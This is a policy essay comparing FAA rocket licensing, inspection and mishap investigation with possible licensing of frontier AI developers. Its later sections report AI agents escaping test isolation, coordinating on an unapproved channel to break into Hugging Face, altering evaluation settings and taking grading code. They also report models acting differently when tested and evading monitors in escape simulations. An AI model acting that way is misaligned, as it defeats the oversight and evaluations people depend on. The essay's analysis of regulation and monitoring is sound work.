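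But two years before the explosion, experts had warned the Turkish authorities in a report about methane at that dump. Nobody has comparable evidence that a particular AI model will cause human extinction. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, but they accept that experts disagree about the probability. The precautionary principle has to make up for that missing evidence, and it may not be strong enough. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the principle requires, and that governments disagree about whether it binds states that have not accepted it in a treaty.

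The argument is more convincing for smaller disasters. After the OpenAI incident of July 2026, a government can hardly claim it could not foresee that an AI agent might escape a test and damage somebody else's computers. If those computers ran a hospital, the right to life would plausibly require the government to have some rules.

The duty is also weakest in China and the United States, the two countries where it matters most. China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty that protects the right to life. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that its main provisions were not self-executing, so American courts would probably not enforce such a duty against the government. The US government has also long maintained that the treaty protects only people on American territory, which would exclude foreign victims of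 an American model.

Even if a court accepted the whole argument, the state would owe only due diligence. It could choose how to meet that duty, and a reporting law like California's might well be enough. Human rights law may therefore already forbid a government from ignoring frontier AI altogether, but it does not make the government responsible for its developers' acts, as Article VI would.

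## What is licensed, and when must the license change?

A state that licensed AI developers would have to choose whether the license covers the company, a single training run, a finished model or the model's release. That choice would determine when the developer must return to its supervisor. The FAA, which faced a similar choice for rockets, licenses a company to fly a particular vehicle or family of vehicles. The company may then fly many times before it has to seek permission again.

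### Getting a launch license

An applicant must consult the FAA before it files anything. The two sides discuss what the license should cover, how the company intends to meet each rule, and when it will supply the proof. After the company applies, the FAA works through five parts of the application, as the Congressional Research Service describes:

- The *safety review* is the main part. The FAA examines the company's safety organization and its analysis of what could go wrong in flight and whom that could hurt.
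- For the *policy review*, the FAA asks the Defense Department, the State Department and other agencies whether the launch would cause trouble for national security, foreign policy or treaty obligations.
- The *payload review* covers the cargo, apart from government payloads and matters that the FCC or the Commerce Department already regulates.
- The *insurance requirement* depends on the FAA's estimate of the maximum probable loss.
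- The *environmental review* covers the effects on the surroundings, though the FAA proposed in July 2026 to let itself waive much of it.

The company also needs a written agreement with air traffic authorities about how they will handle the launch.

The FAA has 180 days to decide on an application, counted from the day it accepts the application, so the consultation beforehand is not included. If information is missing, the agency can pause the count until the applicant provides it. If the FAA misses the deadline, it has to notify two congressional committees, but the applicant still has to wait for a decision.

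A company can also submit its application in pieces. This helps a company that is still designing its rocket, because it can find out early whether the FAA accepts its safety methods.

### Limits on risk

The FAA used to have separate rules for different kinds of vehicle. Its rules for single-use rockets were so detailed that they went out of date, and companies struggled to tell what its very general rules for reusable ones required. Part 450, a single set of launch and reentry regulations, took effect in March 2021 and has governed all new licensing since March 2026.

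Part 450 is mostly performance-based, which means it sets a required result and lets the operator choose how to reach it. The FAA publishes guidance describing methods it will accept, such as its circular on *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), but an operator may propose another method and try to persuade the agency that it works.

Several of the required results are numbers. The main limits for a launch, from eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, are these:

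- *The public as a whole:* no more than 0.0001 expected casualties per launch. A casualty is a death or serious injury, so this allows an average of one in 10,000 launches.
- *Any one member of the public:* no more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty.
- *Aircraft:* no more than a one-in-a-million chance that dangerous debris hits one.

A further rule covers accidents that could hurt many people at once. For each foreseeable kind of failure, the operator must show that expected casualties would be no more than 0.001 if the failure happened. Otherwise, the operator must be able to abort the flight, for instance by destroying the rocket, or convince the FAA that the vehicle has already proved reliable enough.

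### Working out expected casualties

Expected casualties are an average over many imagined repeats of the same launch. The textbook chapter *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* compares this kind of figure to the average number of people that lightning kills in a year. For each place where debris could fall, an analyst multiplies the chance that it falls there by the area in which it would hurt somebody and by the population density.

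Suppose a new rocket has a 5% chance of failing in flight. Most failures would drop it in the sea, but in 1 failure in 100, debris would reach a farming district with 200 people per square kilometer. In 1 in 500, it would reach a town with 2,000 people per square kilometer. In either place, the fragments would hurt anyone within a total area of 400 square meters, or 0.0004 square kilometers.

- District: 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.0004 × 200 = 0.00004 expected casualties
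- Town: 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.0004 × 2,000 = 0.00008 expected casualties

The total is 0.00012, which is over the limit. The company could move the flight path so that only 1 failure in 1,000 reached the town. That would halve the town's figure to 0.00004 and lower the total to 0.00008, which is within the limit.

The rocket would still not satisfy the rule on serious accidents. Dividing 0.00008 by the 5% chance of failure gives 0.0016 expected casualties if the rocket fails, above the limit of 0.001. A new rocket has no record of reliability to point to, so the company would need an abort system. (A real analysis covers many kinds of failure at many points in the flight, and allows for things like people being indoors.)

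Applicants sometimes misread even these rules. According to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026), some companies thought one limit on flight aborts required two separate calculations, and others left out part of the risk. The FAA proposed clearer wording in November.

### One license for many flights

A Part 450 license can cover any number of flights by the same family of vehicles, from several sites. The FAA authorized a record 204 commercial launches and reentries in fiscal year 2025 (FAA, *LIFTOFF*, 2026), though some of them took place under older licenses. It issued only 14 Part 450 licenses in the five years to March 2026 (FAA, 2026).

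For an ordinary flight, the company files information instead of asking for permission. It normally sends the mission details at least 60 days ahead and any updated safety analysis at least 30 days ahead.

The company must keep its application accurate for as long as the license lasts. If it wants to fly in a way the license does not allow, or if a statement that matters to public safety stops being true, it has to apply for a modification. Under eCFR's *Subpart D—Terms and Conditions of a Vehicle Operator License*, a change is material to safety if it affects any of six things:

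- the class of payload
- the type of vehicle
- the type or quantity of hazardous material
- the flight path
- the launch or landing site
- any system, policy, procedure or standard that is critical to safety

The last item is broad enough to cover most changes that matter, but the company first judges whether a procedure is critical. If it wrongly decides that one isn't and doesn't report the change, the FAA may not find out until an inspection or a failure.

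### Varda's stranded capsule

Varda Space Industries, a California startup, grows drug crystals in orbit and brings them back in a capsule less than a meter across. For its first mission, it needed the FAA to allow the launch on a SpaceX rocket and to license the reentry. It also needed the Air Force's consent to land on a military range in Utah. Varda launched on June 12, 2023, without the reentry license or the Air Force's consent.

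Varda had hoped to bring the capsule home as early as mid-July. On September 6 the FAA refused the reentry license because Varda "did not demonstrate compliance with the regulatory requirements", a spokesperson told Ars Technica (quoted in Boing Boing, 2023). Varda asked the FAA to reconsider two days later. The Air Force separately refused the use of its range, citing safety, risk and impact, according to Payload's *USAF and FAA Deny Varda Reentry and Recovery Permission*.

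The FAA issued the license on February 14, 2024. FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) covered a single reentry. The capsule landed safely a week later, more than eight months after launch.

Neither agency publicly identified the requirement Varda had failed to meet. Delian Asparouhov, a co-founder, told SpaceNews that it was "a coordination problem amongst three different groups" that had not done this before. Kelvin Coleman, who ran the FAA's space office, said the agency had let Varda launch "at risk" because of its tight schedule. SpaceNews also reported Varda's reply that it had formal, written permission to launch. These accounts are consistent, because the FAA approved the launch before anyone had established that the capsule could safely come back.

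By September the FAA had little leverage left, because it could refuse a controlled landing but could not keep the capsule in orbit forever. In *Launch of a Reentry Vehicle as a Payload That Requires a Reentry* (2024), a notice published that April, the FAA explained that a vehicle built to survive reentry will almost certainly hit the ground. If it falls on its own, nobody can clear the area first. An operator whose capsule is already in orbit may also lack the fuel to change the plan. The FAA therefore said it would generally not allow such a vehicle to launch without a reentry license.

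In June 2025 the FAA gave Varda a broader license, allowing it to bring back as many capsules as it liked until 2029, according to Patton (2025), *FAA Authorizes Varda Space for Multiple Reentry Missions under Part 450 Rule*.

An AI supervisor could repeat the FAA's original mistake by approving a training run before settling whether the model could be released. If it then refused release, the developer would have spent heavily on a model it could not sell, and thieves could still steal the weights. The supervisor could order the developer to delete them, an option the FAA did not have with the capsule. But it could not copy the FAA's solution exactly, because nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do. It could instead agree with the developer in advance on the tests the model must pass to be released, and on what would happen to the weights if it failed.

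### Is the FAA too slow?

Launch companies complain that licensing is slow and expensive. *Industry Critical of the FAA for Space Launch Licensing Delays*, in The Journal of Space Commerce, quotes a complaint that every Part 450 license had taken significantly longer than 180 days, and some had taken years longer. Dave Cavossa, the president of an industry group, told Congress in 2024 that the consultation was "an endless back-and-forth process" and that licensing could cost millions of dollars per mission.

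FAA officials blamed slow reviews on unfamiliar rules, new vehicles and incomplete applications, and expected reviews to get faster. In January 2025 Coleman cited Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket, which received its license in 114 days.

The FAA measures licensing time from when it accepts an application, but the companies also count the consultation before that, which some say lasts months or years. By June 2025 the FAA had decided nine Part 450 applications, granting eight and refusing one, and by its count only two of the eight licenses had taken more than 180 days. The Congressional Research Service found no analysis of how long the consultation takes on average, so the companies' complaint is hard to check. But a company cannot plan a flight around a deadline that starts only when its application is accepted.

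Mike French, a space policy consultant, suggested a "chess clock" that would count the time each side holds the application. This would suit AI too, if the clock started with the first consultation. If each new model needed its own license, even a 180-day review that finished on time would be too slow for developers that release one every few months.

### The case for licensing the company

Developers would need fewer licenses if each license covered a whole company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI law should mainly regulate companies. Its sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced general-purpose AI. The rules would apply to how the company works, including its security, testing and internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't endorse licensing, but they think the same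 approach could support anything from disclosure rules to the kind of oversight nuclear plants receive.

One strong argument for licensing the developer rather than each model is that some dangers do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's monitoring. A developer might also have a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model that has it. A supervisor who assessed each model separately might approve both and miss the risk of using them together.

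Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI to banking and drugs. A drug that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does next, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its controls fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI service that runs on the developer's computers is more like the bank, since its safety depends on safeguards that the company could weaken tomorrow. (Published weights are more like the drug.)

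A company license would also spare regulators from defining a "new model" when developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to new tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a company report regularly on what its models can do and disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability or a serious risk. Somebody would still have to judge what "substantial" means, much as a launch company has to judge what is critical to safety.

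A company could try to split itself up to stay below the spending limit, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious. A more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may become cheap to develop, and a $1 billion limit would then miss many of the companies that have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for risky models behind the frontier.

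### The case for computing thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds based on computing power in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will take before it starts, but can test the model's abilities only after training has produced a model to test. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and a high threshold leaves out most small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler recommend using computation to identify models that deserve a closer look, not to decide what precautions those models need.

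But a model can become more capable without a much larger training run. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, even though Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used less computation than the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. The same model also performs better when it has more time to think, which a threshold based only on training does not measure.

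It is also unclear what computation should count toward the threshold. If a training run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the law has to specify whether the lost work counts. It also has to specify whether to count computation used to produce artificial training data, or to keep training a model while people use it. Each answer gives a developer near the threshold a way to stay under it.

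If a legislature listed dangerous abilities and required a license for any model that has them, it would reward developers for not testing their models. A company that never tested for a listed ability could say it had no reason to apply.

These problems make computing power a bad test of whether a particular model is safe. They matter less if the threshold only decides which companies need a license. A developer that had trained one very large model would then need a license covering everything it did, including its small models. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both come close to this, although neither requires a license.

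### One developer's year

The four choices are easier to compare by following an imaginary developer for a year. Suppose a *company license* approves the developer's plans for security, testing and use, and the developer needs new approval only if those plans change materially. The other three licenses apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A *training-run license* requires approval before each run, a *model license* before anyone inside or outside the company uses the finished model, and a *release license* before the public can use it.

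| What the developer does | Company license | Training-run license | Model license | Release license |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January: starts a run of 3 × 10^26 operations under its usual plans | No | Yes | No | No |
| May: lets staff use the finished model | No | No | Yes | No |
| June: runs 500 copies together, with internet access for the first time | Yes | No | No | No |
| July: trains the model a little more, which makes it far better at hacking | Depends on the plans | No | Unclear | No |
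| August: releases the model to the public | No | No | No | Yes |
| September: adjusts the model to flatter users less | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| October: releases a small but capable model, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations | No | No | No | No |
| December: moves the weights to another company's data center | Yes | No | No | No |

The June experiment is the most worrying event of the year because it resembles the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. Only the company license would require the developer to ask the supervisor before running it. Under a release license, the supervisor might not learn of the model until August, after staff had used it for three months.

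The company license has the opposite weakness. The developer could train its most powerful model yet and release it to millions of people without a new decision by the supervisor, as long as it followed plans already approved. Those plans might have been written when models were much weaker.

An AI supervisor could get around this by licensing the company and adapting the FAA's list of material changes to specify which changes need approval. A new training method, or a training run much larger than any before, could be treated like a new type of vehicle, and dangerous skills, such as hacking or virology, like hazardous material. Who can use the model and which tools and networks it can reach would correspond to the flight path, and the data center to the launch site. Weakening a safeguard would count as a change to a safety-critical system.

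Under that list, the developer would need approval in May, June, July, August and December. It would only have to file information to start the January run, make the September adjustment and release the small model, provided its approved plans already covered such work. Five approvals a year would be unworkable if each took 180 days, so the supervisor would have to decide most within days or weeks.

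### Why nobody can do the same calculation for a model

The FAA can be flexible about methods because it can check the results. Under Part 450, an operator's risk analysis must be statistically valid, and its results must either match the evidence from earlier accidents and tests or be more cautious. Engineers have examined wreckage and measured how fragments fall, and their findings remain valid because the physics doesn't change.

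To estimate how many deaths a model would cause by helping someone make a biological weapon, a supervisor would have to multiply the number of people likely to try in a year, the chance that they get past the safeguards, the chance that the model's help makes the difference between failure and success, and the number of deaths from a successful attack. If each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 in either direction, and the supervisor could not tell whether the model met a limit like the FAA's.

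Better data would improve some of these estimates, but attackers, unlike falling debris, look for weak points in a safety plan. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. And because developers keep finding unexpected abilities in their models, the list of possible failures is less complete than an engineer's list of the ways a fuel tank might burst.

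The contrast has limits, because a new rocket has no flight history and its estimated chance of failure is partly a judgment based on other new rockets. Some parts of AI risk can also be measured, such as how long skilled testers need to get past a model's safeguards. But a supervisor has no agreed way to turn those hours into expected casualties. If an AI law only required developers to keep risk low and let them choose their own methods, it would copy the freedom of Part 450 without the numerical risk limit used to hold operators accountable.

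### What safety cases offer instead

Some researchers would replace the number with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other industries have relied on such arguments for decades. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe the main arguments that an AI developer could make. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, even when testers try hard to bring out its abilities. If it is able to, the developer could argue that outside controls, such as monitoring and restricted access, would stop it. A developer that could not rely on controls either would have to show that the model would behave well anyway. (For much more powerful systems, Clymer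 and colleagues also consider relying on the judgment of trustworthy AI advisers.)

The first argument is the easiest to test, but it gets weaker as models improve. A developer that claims its model cannot hack a bank can hire hackers to try with the model's help. If they fail after a serious effort, that is decent evidence for the claim, though more skilled hackers might have succeeded. If hackers do succeed, the developer has to rely on its controls instead, and the supervisor has to judge how well those controls would work against an opponent it has not yet met.

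Anthropic tried something like this in 2025, when it published a pilot report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Outsiders can dispute the reasoning behind that conclusion, which makes the report more useful than a bare assurance, but they cannot check the conclusion against a limit as an FAA engineer would.

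Safety cases can also go badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, largely because the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI developer with a finished model and impatient customers would be tempted to make the same assumption. The supervisor would therefore need staff who could find flaws in a developer's safety case, and the right to run tests that the developer had not chosen.

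A safety case would at least make it clearer when a license has to change. The developer would list the claims its argument depends on, such as that the model has no internet access or that hired hackers could not use it to break into a bank. If one of those claims stopped being true, the developer would have to stop relying on the argument and go back to the supervisor, just as a launch company must when its application is no longer accurate. In the imaginary year, the June experiment would make the first claim false and the July training might make the second false, and nobody would have to decide whether the developer had built a new model.

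## Can the supervisor see what happens after licensing?

A list of changes that need approval is useful only if the supervisor finds out when one of them happens. Space regulators rely on inspectors, company reports, and accident inquiries, which the companies usually run themselves. The regulators see most around a launch and much less once a satellite is in orbit.

### Inspectors at a launch

American law gives the FAA broad access. U.S. Code's *§ 50907. Monitoring activities* requires a company with a launch license to let the government place an observer at its launch site, at the factories where contractors build the rocket, and at the place where workers attach the payload. eCFR's *Part 405—Compliance and Enforcement* adds testing and training facilities, and lets the FAA decide how often and how closely to monitor. Under eCFR's *§ 450.219 Records*, companies must also keep for three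 years the records that would show whether a launch complied with its license.

Inspectors start well before launch day, according to the FAA's *Compliance, Enforcement & Mishap*. They watch the company install and test its flight safety system, which can destroy a rocket that strays off course, and attend rehearsals. During the countdown, they check that staff follow the agreed procedures. Afterward, they sit in on the company's reviews and write up any violations.

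Some launch companies have tried to limit what inspectors hear. *FAA Access to Communication Networks During Launch*, a legal memo (Megan-Posch and Brown, 2024), describes how inspectors noticed staff discussing the countdown on channels the FAA could not listen to. The companies argued that inspectors were entitled only to the channels named in the communications plan each company had filed. The FAA's lawyers concluded instead that an inspector may listen to any channel in use during a licensed activity. The filing requirement the companies relied on was itself a safety rule, dating from a 1993 Pegasus rocket launch in which poor communication had contributed to a mishap.

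The inspectors could notice the missing conversations because they were monitoring the launches. Someone reading a quarterly report would have had little chance of noticing them.

But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023) that the FAA used to send seven inspectors to a launch. Because launches have become so frequent, it now sends three when it considers the risk lower, though it still sends larger teams to flights with people aboard.

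The license also limits what the FAA oversees. In April 2019, a SpaceX vehicle exploded during a ground test. The FAA did not treat this as a mishap because SpaceX had not yet chosen which vehicle would fly, so the test was not part of preparing for a particular launch. A license that covered only released AI models would likewise not cover incidents during training.

### Why supervision thins out in orbit

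Inspectors can't visit a satellite in orbit, and no American agency has general authority over what it does there. Military radars and telescopes can track where a satellite is, but they usually can't show why it moved, how much fuel it has left or who is sending it commands. The operator knows these things from telemetry, the measurements that the satellite sends down.

Regulators therefore depend on reports. When the FCC licensed SpaceX's second-generation Starlink satellites in 2022, it required the company to report twice a year on satellites that had failed and on maneuvers to avoid collisions. SpaceX reported about 25,000 such maneuvers for the six months to May 2023 and about 144,000 for the six months to May 2025. At least part of the increase came from the fleet's growth and from SpaceX's decision to move its satellites for much smaller risks. The FCC would struggle to separate these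 two effects without the company's help.

*Remote sensing* is easier to check because operators control their imaging satellites and receive the pictures through ground stations, which Commerce Department officials can inspect. Operators must also certify in writing each year that the facts in their licenses are still true. This makes someone at the company review the license and answer for any false statement, but it doesn't reveal anything the company hasn't noticed or prefers to hide.

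France keeps more technical control. Under its 2008 space law, authorized officials may enter the premises where a company conducts space operations. They may also give the operator instructions at any time if they think safety, public health or the environment requires it, without having to show that the operator has broken a rule. They need not consult the operator first if the danger is immediate.

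The French space agency, CNES, can destroy a rocket in flight after it launches from the spaceport in French Guiana. It ordered the destruction of a Vega C on December 20, 2022, when the rocket lost thrust and left its planned path with two imaging satellites aboard. Many American rockets instead carry a system, supplied by the launch company, that can destroy the vehicle automatically.

CNES can give such instructions partly because it runs the range and has decades of experience in developing rockets. A government without comparable AI expertise could copy the French law and still not know what instructions to give. The power would still be useful, because a supervisor who learned that a thousand AI agents had escaped a test could order the developer to disconnect them immediately and leave any dispute about violations for later.

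### Who investigates an accident?

Before it licenses a launch company, the FAA approves the company's plan for handling mishaps. A mishap is any of nine kinds of event, including a serious injury, the unplanned loss of a vehicle, dangerous debris outside the expected area, and a flight that fails to go as planned. After a mishap, the company must preserve the evidence and send the FAA a preliminary written report within five days. The FAA can then investigate the mishap itself or authorize an operator-led investigation, which the company conducts under FAA oversight.

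GAO's auditors spent two years examining these inquiries. They analyzed FAA data on commercial launches from 2000 to mid-January 2023, read the mishap reports, and conducted 42 interviews with officials, launch companies, spaceports and a space insurer, among others. They counted 50 mishaps in 433 launches, or about 12%. None of them killed or seriously injured a member of the public, or did significant damage to the public's property. (One killed a crew member, in the 2014 breakup of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo.)

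The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, led the inquiry into that death. The FAA was the lead agency for the other 49 mishaps and left each investigation to the company involved.

FAA officials defended this by saying that each company knows its own vehicle best, and that inquiries by the agency's staff would take 10 to 20 times longer. The first point is fair, because rocket designs are close to unique. But the agency had never run such an inquiry itself, so its estimate of the delay was untested.

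GAO found signs that companies investigate themselves too narrowly. One company attributed a mishap to a structural failure without explaining how or why the structure had failed. Since 2020 the FAA has paid the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center, to review some of the companies' investigations. In one case the company had found two likely direct causes, and the reviewers also found problems in how it developed its rockets. NASA conducted its own investigations of two mishaps and also reached broader conclusions than the companies had. In one, the company blamed a flaw in a tank's material, while NASA blamed the company's basic processes.

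FAA officials replied that they had asked the Aerospace Corporation for a broader analysis, so the difference did not prove that the companies had done a bad job. That is true, and the center had reviewed only four inquiries by August 2023. But if a company concludes that a weak bolt caused a failure, it will replace the bolt, and if the underlying problem is that nobody checks bolts, something else will break. The FAA had not done its own evaluation, so it could not show how often companies missed the underlying problem.

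The FAA also had no good way of knowing whether companies were candid. In about 11% of mishaps, investigators found that the company had committed a related violation of a rule or license condition. The FAA expects companies to report such violations themselves, and its officials told GAO they did not believe any company had ever failed to do so. Six months after GAO published its audit, the FAA's lawyers were writing about the unshared countdown channels.

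Operator-led investigations can be rigorous. When Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket failed in 2022, the company led the inquiry, which resulted in 21 corrective actions, including organizational changes. Jones (2023) reported in *FAA's launch mishap investigations need a rethink, government report finds* that the next flight was planned for about 15 months after the failure. The NTSB and two NASA offices observed the inquiry, which may have made it more rigorous.

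GAO made two recommendations, and the FAA agreed with both. One was to evaluate whether the mishap process works. In September 2025, the FAA sent GAO a written evaluation and reported improvements such as new software for tracking each mishap and updated procedures for returning to flight. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented.

GAO's other recommendation, to set criteria for when a company may investigate its own mishaps, is still open. The FAA replied that its regulations already authorize license holders to lead these investigations, but that doesn't answer GAO's question about when the FAA would refuse to let them.

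### Starship from 63 fixes to four

SpaceX's Starship, the most powerful rocket ever flown, has tested this system more than any other vehicle. Its first flight, on April 20, 2023, wrecked the launch pad and ended in an explosion over the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX led the inquiry, which produced 63 corrective actions. According to FAA (2023), these included new hardware to prevent leaks and fires, a stronger launch pad, and more testing of the automatic destruct system. Before Starship could fly again, SpaceX had to make every change that affected public safety and get its license modified. The second flight also ended in explosions, and Fortune (2024) reported another 17 corrective actions.

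In 2025 the FAA twice let Starship fly before SpaceX had finished explaining the previous failure, as it had for the fourth flight in June 2024. The agency introduced this option in 2020 and had granted it four times by March 2023. To qualify, a company must take steps to prevent a recurrence and show either that the mishap did not endanger the public or that it has dealt with the danger.

The seventh Starship exploded on January 16, 2025. *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article carried by To Vima, reported from FAA documents that burning debris fell over parts of the Caribbean for about 50 minutes and endangered aircraft more than the public had known. The aviation magazine FLYING wrote that SpaceX was reportedly slow to tell the FAA about the explosion. ProPublica found that a plane carrying 283 people ran low on fuel, and its pilot declared an emergency and crossed a debris zone to reach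 an airport.

Six weeks later, the FAA cleared the eighth flight while the inquiry into the seventh was still open (Reuters' *FAA OKs SpaceX Starship Flight 8 launch after mishap*, 2025). The eighth rocket blew up in March at a similar point in its flight. The explosion delayed 171 departures by an average of 28 minutes, and controllers diverted 28 flights and put 40 in holding patterns (FLYING's *FAA Approves SpaceX Starship Return to Flight With New Safety Considerations*). The FAA did not close the inquiry into the seventh flight until March 31, with 11 corrective actions (Reuters' *US FAA closes one of two SpaceX Starship probes*).

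Finishing the inquiry into the seventh flight before allowing the eighth might not have prevented the second failure. SpaceX said publicly that the two failures had "distinctly different" causes and that its fixes from the seventh flight had worked, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA clears SpaceX to launch its 9th Starship super heavy rocket*. But early clearance is supposed to depend on the danger to the public, which was much the same both times, whatever the cause. The FAA nearly doubled the area closed to aircraft for the ninth flight (Via Satellite, 2025), but it would have been better to do so for the eighth, after the first explosion.

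Starship's ninth flight took off in May 2025 while the inquiry into the eighth was still open, and it also failed. SpaceX lost the upper stage over the Indian Ocean, and nobody reported any injuries. The FAA accepted the company's findings that August, according to The Spokesman-Review (2025).

On May 22, 2026, the twelfth Starship's booster failed to relight all its engines and hit the Gulf of Mexico at high speed. Five days later the FAA ordered another SpaceX-led investigation. The agency promised to "be involved in every step of the process" and to approve the final report, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). This time SpaceX did not fly before the inquiry closed on July 13. According to the report, the probable causes were heat damage to the propulsion system and wrong settings in an engine alarm.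 Xinhua's *SpaceX targets Thursday for new Starship flight test* (2026) listed four corrective actions.

Outsiders can't easily tell why the number of corrective actions fell from 63 to four. The rocket may well have improved, and Starship reached orbit for the first time in September 2026. But SpaceX drafts the reports, the FAA publishes only short summaries, and one long-standing fault can count as a single action or as ten. An upper-stage engine also failed in May, and SpaceX announced changes to address "the interconnected causes" without explaining what they were, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026). The FAA presumably knows more. Unlike the FAA, the NTSB publishes its reports, so outsiders can judge whether investigators asked the right questions.

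### What an AI inspector would need

A launch company gathers its staff, its vehicle and its most dangerous work in one place for one countdown, and inspectors can plan their week around it. A frontier developer runs experiments day and night on computers that may be in several states. An inspector standing in a data center would see rows of humming cabinets. Nearly everything worth inspecting is in records, or in people's heads:

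- *Logs* of what AI agents did and which computers they contacted, together with the reasoning they wrote down along the way. After an incident, these are the flight data. The supervisor would have to specify in the license how long the company keeps them, because a large company can generate too many to store forever.
- *Internal models*, including versions without the safeguards the public gets. The inspector would need a complete list of them and a chance to run tests that the company hasn't chosen.
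- *Training records*, which show what data went into a model, what behavior the training rewarded and what the company changed after a bad test result. The inspector could compare them with the computing bill, since a large training run missing from the list would still have used a great deal of electricity and chip time.
- *Interviews with staff*, without a manager present. Engineers often know which safeguard is unreliable long before anybody writes it down.

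An inspector would also need the right to see material that the developer did not think to list. FAA lawyers had to state this right explicitly for countdown channels, and an AI law could include it from the start.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's July 2026 incident began during a test of its agents' hacking skills. The company had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the outside world, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

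In August 2026, the independent evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI has also disclosed that on July 19 five agents, building on what others had done, ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

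METR needed records from inside OpenAI to count the agents and infer their goals. As a private organization, it had no legal power to demand those records and could use only what OpenAI chose to share. It did well with that access, publishing an account by the following month that gave more detail about the causes than the FAA usually gives about a rocket. But OpenAI could have refused to share its records, and another developer might refuse in the future.

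The message board is a hard case for any inspection regime. A rule like the FAA's, which gives inspectors access to every channel the company uses, would not have covered a channel the company did not know about. If OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, as Sanders and Casar say, an inspector relying on the company's monitoring would have been just as late.

Inspectors might have done more good before the test began. FAA staff watch a company install and test its flight safety system so that they can find any faults before a flight. An AI inspector could similarly ask the developer to demonstrate that its agents are isolated, and bring in a specialist to look for ways they could get out. This is ordinary computer security work and doesn't require predicting what the agents will try to do.

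A supervisor would also have to decide who investigates after an incident. Under a 2022 agreement between the two agencies, the NTSB takes over from the FAA when a space mishap kills or seriously injures someone, or when debris hits outside property and could have killed or seriously injured someone. An AI law that copied this threshold would leave the investigation of the Hugging Face case to OpenAI, since nobody was hurt. A better trigger for AI would be a loss of control or any damage to someone else's computers. The developer's engineers would still do much of the technical work, but someone outside the company would choose the questions and sign the report.

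### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's other recent inquiry examined a claim in an Anthropic risk report and did not follow an accident. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR published its review, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20, 2026.

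METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods used would detect a higher risk if there was one.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best evidence so far that confidential access matters. Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critic see the examples and publish the criticism. A supervisor cannot count on every developer to do that, which is the main reason to require access by law.

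Reviews of this kind also go out of date. METR's review covered the situation in July. If a review finds that the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, that conclusion holds only until the models become capable enough.

### Records that explain less

Developers have been able to monitor their models partly because many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A person or another AI can read that reasoning and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. This has been one of the more useful ways to see what a model is doing, and an inspector's logs would be much less informative without the written reasoning.

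The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor models. Models increasingly solve hard problems without it, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated tests where models were told to escape weak confinement, recent models also more often than earlier ones got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

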